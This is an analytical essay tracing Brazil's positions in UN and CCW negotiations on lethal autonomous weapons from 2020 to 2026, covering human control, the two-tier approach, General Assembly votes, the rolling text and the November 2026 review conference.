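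This partly answers Wall's second objection, because the standard varies with the situation. But "defensive" is a poor dividing line. Governments often describe their own operations as defensive, and they can use the same munition to guard a border or attack across it. Brazil's reasons concern speed and who is at risk, and a rule could refer to those directly. It might, for example, let a weapon act alone only against missiles and similar objects, and only if a person could not respond in time. Brazil also wrote that people must keep the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate, and it stated no exception for defence, so the crew of an air-defence gun would presumably still need a way to switch it off.

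### The disrupted talks of 2020

The pandemic prevented the GGE from meeting in June and August 2020 as planned. According to Laura Bruun's review for SIPRI, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, most states wanted to continue online or with some delegates in the room. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could attend in person. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also objected to remote meetings, citing time differences and unequal technology. Pakistan and Venezuela supported a treaty, so they were probably not objecting in order to avoid one.

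The group finally held a mixed session from 21 to 25 September, by which time Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had replaced Karklins as chair. According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 member states took part. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The November session did not take place, and the disagreement contributed to delaying the CCW's annual Meeting. States did not settle their dates and office holders for 2021 until April of that year.

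Wall had objected to the term "human control", but at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke at the September session used it. At least 16 of those, including Brazil, referred to "meaningful human control", while Britain and the United States preferred "human–machine teaming". According to Bruun, states agreed that control is a means of ensuring compliance with the law and depends heavily on context, which was much of what Wall had argued.

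Brazil also treated human control as an ethical matter, not only as a means of obeying the law. Brazil and eight other states, including Germany, submitted a paper that linked human control to ethics. In 2021 it joined Austria, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand in a similar submission. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes the two questions that this group wanted governments to ask: "can the weapon be used in accordance with the law?" and "should we use this weapon?" If the second question is separate from the first, a weapon that fully complied with humanitarian law might still be unacceptable.

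### The joint paper with Chile and Mexico

In June 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted a joint paper on elements for a future framework "conducive to a legally binding instrument". The three countries formally introduced it in Geneva on 5 August, and UNODA lists it among that year's written contributions.

The three states generally spoke as a group at the GGE's autumn session. According to Human Rights Watch, they called for bans on autonomous weapons that made life-and-death decisions, lacked human control, left no way to attribute responsibility, or were too complex for a person to understand or explain. The last ban would cover many of the self-learning weapons that worried Brazil in WP.4. The three also wanted new rules on how states develop and use autonomous weapons, and they pointed out that existing law does not contain the concept of meaningful human control.

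Brazil had moved some way from the 2018 proposal and now supported bans on some weapons and rules for the rest, an approach that diplomats call "two-tier". It also brought in human rights law, which applies to policing as well as war, and warned that targeting algorithms might amplify social bias.

### The deadlock of 2021

The GGE met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, under the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. It was supposed to agree on recommendations for the CCW's review conference in December. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's review of that year, reports that most delegations wanted the recommendations to include the term "human control", but that Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it. Austria and Brazil argued that humanitarian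 law requires value judgments that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks might improve compliance.

The group could not agree on a substantive report, so Pecsteen issued his draft as a chair's summary on his own responsibility. Accounts differ on who was to blame. Vincent Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of 2022, points mainly to Russia, followed by India and Cuba. *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, by the British campaign group UNA-UK, names Britain, the United States, India and Russia. The two accounts probably describe different disputes. Boulanin is writing about resistance to the chair's text, and UNA-UK about resistance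 to regulation. Cuba had supported a treaty the year before, so its opposition to the draft does not show that it was against new law.

The review conference of 13 to 17 December did not agree to negotiate either. It told the GGE to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022, half as many as in 2021. Delegations had settled most of the wording in private before the conference. On the last day, Brazil and fifteen other states issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of the consensus rule. The statement did not name Russia, but Boulanin believes Russia was the target.

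### Brazil in the chair

Eight weeks later, on 11 February 2022, CCW states appointed a Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Soares Damico, to chair the GGE. They used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline, so Russia evidently did not object. The job made it harder for Brazil to campaign for a treaty, since a chair has to seek wording that every delegation can accept. None of the ten working papers of 2022 lists Brazil as a sponsor. One of them, Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022), was based on the 2021 joint paper, and Brazil's name is probably missing from it because Damico was chair.

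Chile and Mexico proposed banning weapons that people cannot control, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Operators would have to supervise other weapons constantly and be able to interrupt an attack, and these weapons would not be allowed to change their mission parameters without human approval. Legal reviewers would have to refuse a weapon if they had "less than full certainty" about matters such as its reliability, a test that few complex weapons of any kind could pass.

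Damico's first session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion. Russia asked for a postponement, complaining among other things that sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument over whether the meeting could go ahead, Damico made the rest of the session informal. The normal rules of procedure no longer applied, so delegations could discuss the proposals but not take formal decisions. He held further informal meetings in April and June.

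These discussions brought positions closer together. Boulanin found that most states could now accept the two-tier approach as a way of developing the rules. Even the United States, which had submitted a paper on voluntary good practice with five allies, acknowledged that this need not rule out the two-tier approach. But it held that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the content of the rules before deciding whether to make them binding.

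For the formal session of 25 to 29 July, Damico drafted a report that covered possible limits on the weapons, the human involvement that humanitarian law requires, and the responsibility of states. Russia took up much of the session with procedural objections, many of them about the participation of non-governmental organisations, and Cuba and India sometimes supported Russia. The group adopted a report on the last day, but only after removing most of Damico's text.

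The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) contains what remained. States recognised two points that were already law: a state is responsible for violations of international law that it commits involving autonomous weapons, and the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey humanitarian law. The report lists the options that delegations had raised, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, without choosing between them. It recommends that the group "intensify" its work. It does not use the phrase "human control", which Brazil had called the cornerstone of the subject two years earlier.

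Damico also chaired the sessions of March and May 2023, which produced a more substantial report. The GGE concluded that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with humanitarian law. It also advised states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. The conclusions resemble the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and limits the others. But the prohibition restates existing law and the limits are only advice, so a government that saw no need for a treaty could accept both. The report did not include a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

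### Was the consensus rule to blame?

Stop Killer Robots, Chile and Mexico concluded after the 2022 session that the CCW had reached a dead end. Stop Killer Robots later repeated the criticism in *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, arguing that a small group of states had abused the consensus rule and that others had weakened strong language to satisfy them. France, India and the United States still considered the CCW the right forum, and many delegations praised Damico's attempts at a compromise.

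The critics are right about the reports, since little remained in the 2022 text once every state had to agree. But a majority vote would not have settled everything, because Canada, Israel and the United States had also opposed "human control" and could have refused to join a treaty that contained the term. The 2023 report shows that Russia did not block every statement of substance. Damico's main personal contribution was probably his decision to make the March 2022 session informal, which saved the discussion but could not produce an agreement.

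Supporters of a treaty were already working in other forums. In October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States, though it did not call for a separate process. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding instrument, according to UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) reports that 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in November 2023.

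## Regional declarations, the General Assembly and the push for negotiations, 2023 to 2026

Costa Rica hosted the conference on 23 and 24 February 2023, while Damico was still chairing the GGE. In the final text, the Belén Communiqué, delegates recognised the need for a binding instrument that would guarantee meaningful human control through both prohibitions and regulations. Brazil was apparently one supporter among many. UNA-UK's count of 33 governments equals the number of independent states in Latin America and the Caribbean, so it must include Brazil.

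A month later, the Ibero-American heads of state and government met in Santo Domingo and adopted a special communiqué that echoed the Belén text. They promised to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument and to work towards common positions. Brazil and 21 other states sent the communiqué to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024, and the United Nations published it in a report on states' views. The 22 included Spain, which had backed a non-binding declaration in 2017, and Portugal, so the position now had supporters in NATO.

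Several of Brazil's neighbours had gone further and written a draft treaty. Argentina and twelve other states submitted the text, called "Protocol VI", to the CCW in July 2022, and Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined them later. Brazil's chairmanship explains why it stayed out at first, but it still had not joined by May 2024, a year after Damico's last session.

### Votes in the General Assembly

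Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so a large majority can outvote Russia or the United States. However, the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations. It can instruct UN staff to write a report or organise a meeting, but it cannot oblige a government to give up a weapon or to negotiate. Drafts go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

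| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 in favour | 152 in favour | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | 166 in favour | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 80/57 (draft L.41) | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | That CCW states complete their elements for an instrument |

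The 2024 and 2025 committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Small changes in the totals mean little. In 2024 the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the General Assembly because five states, including Grenada and Botswana, added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2026 the campaign reported on another resolution in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

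Brazil was one of 16 states that proposed the 2024 draft UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and one of 21 that proposed draft L.41 in 2025. Neither text called for treaty negotiations to begin. L.41 came closest by asking CCW states to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged "further exchanges" but did not arrange any, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

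The text became slightly weaker before it was adopted. In the draft of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the sponsors affirmed that international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, applies to autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly left this out of the final version, which mentions only the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and the sponsors could probably have won a vote on the original wording, so the change suggests that they wanted a broad majority more than a strong text.

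In his 2024 report, the Secretary-General repeated his call for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In their replies to him, states disagreed over where to negotiate it. Several feared that parallel talks outside the GGE would be counterproductive and fragment work on the subject, while others thought that other forums could include more countries and link the issue to related topics.

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Brazil spoke three times, on the work of the GGE, on security and on ethics, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many states there called for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked governments to meet again and to adopt a resolution that set the goal of negotiating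 a treaty in 2026, but L.41 included neither another meeting nor that goal.

In the First Committee that October, Brazil took a firmer position than the resolution it was sponsoring. Brazil said the use of force "must always be subject to meaningful human control and oversight" and that nobody may delegate accountability for life-and-death decisions to algorithms. It also said the GGE's draft text was already good enough to start negotiations.

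### Brazil and the rolling text

That draft was the "rolling text", which the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising since 2024. The group's mandate, which ran until 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

On 3 March 2025 the group discussed how the text should describe the weapons. Brazil proposed an extra paragraph to explain the word "lethal", using language from the Red Cross. Sierra Leone reads out the wording in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of that day's second meeting. A weapon would count as lethal if it could injure or kill people, or damage, destroy or neutralise objects, so a munition built only to destroy radars would fall within the text. Brazil had made the same point in 2017.

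Colombia and South Africa supported the idea. Sierra Leone and the Red Cross would have preferred to delete "lethal" but accepted the explanation as a compromise. Israel wanted to keep the word and leave it undefined. It argued that covering non-lethal force would draw the talks into policing, which is outside the CCW, and that states disagreed too much about lethality to define it. Israel's objection is understandable, since Brazil's paragraph would keep the word but remove nearly all of its restrictive effect.

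A second dispute concerned which weapons the draft should cover. The draft included weapons that can "identify and/or select" and engage targets without human intervention. Israel, Singapore and South Korea wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland objected.

The Red Cross distinguished identifying a target, which means setting a general profile such as a type of tank, from selecting one, which means matching a particular object to that profile. It explained that if a commander enters the profile and a drone then searches an area and attacks whatever fits, the commander has done the identifying. Under the cumulative reading, which requires the weapon to do both, the drone would not be an autonomous weapon, although no person chose the particular tank it hit. Israel reasonably worried that looser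 wording might cover ordinary homing missiles that soldiers fire at a specific target. The Red Cross reading excludes those missiles because it covers only weapons that select the target themselves.

Brazil was now defending a broad definition. The longer one in its 2020 paper would have excluded this drone unless it could learn, so Brazil's 2025 position is better on this point.

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists one national working paper from Brazil among the March 2025 documents. The paper proposed using an ethical robotics standard from the engineers' association IEEE to build confidence between states. The standard is "ontological", meaning that it sets a common vocabulary. The proposal continues Brazil's 2020 plan for engineering benchmarks.

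### The statement of 42 states

At the September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 39 CCW parties, including itself, and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, called the rolling text "a sufficient basis for negotiations", although it was still a work in progress. The 42 states said they were ready to begin negotiations within the CCW, where they could settle the remaining issues.

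This statement had wider support than the 2018 proposal, which had three sponsors. Its supporters included France and Germany, which in 2018 had wanted only a political declaration, as well as Italy, Sweden and Pakistan. Britain did not join, and Article 36 complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join either, nor did Argentina, Cuba and Venezuela, though these last three had joined the Ibero-American communiqué.

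The wording partly explains this breadth. The 42 states spoke of negotiating "an instrument" without calling it "legally binding", so a government could sign without promising to accept a treaty. They also noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while Brazil on its own still said "meaningful human control". In a separate paper that November, Brazil (2025) reiterated its commitment to a legally binding instrument.

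Procedural disputes prevented any substantive discussion at the CCW's annual Meeting in November 2025, for the third year in a row, and In den Bosch could not even present an oral report. Brazil called this regrettable. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) instead circulated the joint statement as a working paper, now on behalf of 42 parties and two observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer on the list.

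Support grew quickly after that. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 70, plus six states outside the convention.

### The elements of September 2026 and the seven-state proposal

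The GGE's last session under its mandate overran into Saturday, 5 September 2026, when the 128 parties agreed on a set of elements. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. For the first time, Russia, the United States and Brazil had all accepted the same text on what an instrument might contain.

They had to give up content to get it. Løvold (2026), a Geneva-based writer who favours a treaty, reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian delegates got widely supported provisions deleted or weakened. This gives some force to a warning from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which had urged states the month before not to let anyone cut the text down, because whatever survived would be the starting point for negotiations.

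In October, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin. A group open to all states would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, build on the September elements and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual Meeting.

Unlike Brazil's 2018 proposal with Austria and Chile, which named a purpose but had no timetable, the new text set a timetable but specified no prohibitions or restrictions. After eight years, the sponsors evidently feared delay more than a weak starting text. This was reasonable, since negotiators can strengthen a draft but cannot start negotiating without a mandate. Still, it left the weakened elements as the only guide to what the protocol should do.

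### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled.

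In a Reuters story carried by Brazil's public news agency, Farge (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Brazil's group of seven states "led the push" for a treaty within one year. But only about a dozen states backed that deadline. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, so Brazil's group wanted a treaty sooner than most of its allies did.

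Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts in square brackets, the sign that a phrase is in dispute. Some wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". Another passage had the protocol mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
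- On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- Overnight it turned into an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty.
- By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

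The conference adopted this last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. States have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and have not decided whether it will be binding.

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres had used the second phrase in his message. Delegates said informally that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, the majority's concessions on the form of the instrument were never likely to gain Russia's support. The disputed language about codifying existing law fits the older Russian and American view that humanitarian law is already sufficient. Løvold blames both governments, but the specific objections he describes from the last hours came from Russia.

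The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. The diplomat had a point. The 2021 review conference asked only for "possible measures", and the mandate that followed was for elements of an instrument, whereas states are now to produce the instrument itself. But the mandate uses the same verb as in 2021, and the consensus rule still allows either Russia or the United States to stop the work at any point.

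Neither Farge nor Løvold quotes a Brazilian official on the outcome. The Brazilian agency wrote in its headline that countries "will negotiate" rules by 2028, although Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

### Routes around the consensus rule

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party may propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference, which every state may attend. The result could still be a CCW protocol. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August 2026 in case the review conference failed.

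The 70 parties that had called for negotiations by September would form a majority, but they had not endorsed this procedure, and six defections would be enough to lose that majority. Germany, one of the 42 states for which Brazil spoke, had told the GGE in March 2025 that the group was "the only appropriate forum" for the subject. Governments willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States may be less willing to do so over their objections.

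Article 8 also determines only whether a conference meets. The participants would have to agree on how to make decisions, and opponents could attend and demand consensus again. Opponents who lost that argument could stay out of any resulting protocol, because CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them.

The alternative is to negotiate outside the CCW, either independently or through the General Assembly, as Docherty had suggested in Rio. Human Rights Watch (2022) gave four reasons for doing so: CCW states lack a common purpose, decide by consensus, set no deadlines and have not reliably protected the participation of others. Negotiators outside the CCW could set a deadline and keep the prohibitions dropped from the Geneva text.

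However, several states had told the Secretary-General that they feared fragmentation, and the main military powers would probably not join a separate treaty. The second objection has weakened somewhat since November. The point of staying in the CCW was to bind those powers, and two of them have now shown how little they will accept there. A separate treaty might at least bind its own members and give them a common standard for the weapons they buy. The Assembly's large majorities are weak evidence that such a treaty would succeed, though, because the resolution that 164 states voted for in 2025 required very little of them.

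Brazil has so far kept to the CCW. Its November 2025 paper called on states to preserve and strengthen the convention and described the coming review conference as a test of their commitment to it. The joint statement asked for negotiations "within the CCW", and neither document mentions Article 8 or an outside process. In 2023, by contrast, the Ibero-American leaders had agreed to pursue the matter in the CCW "and other multilateral forums".
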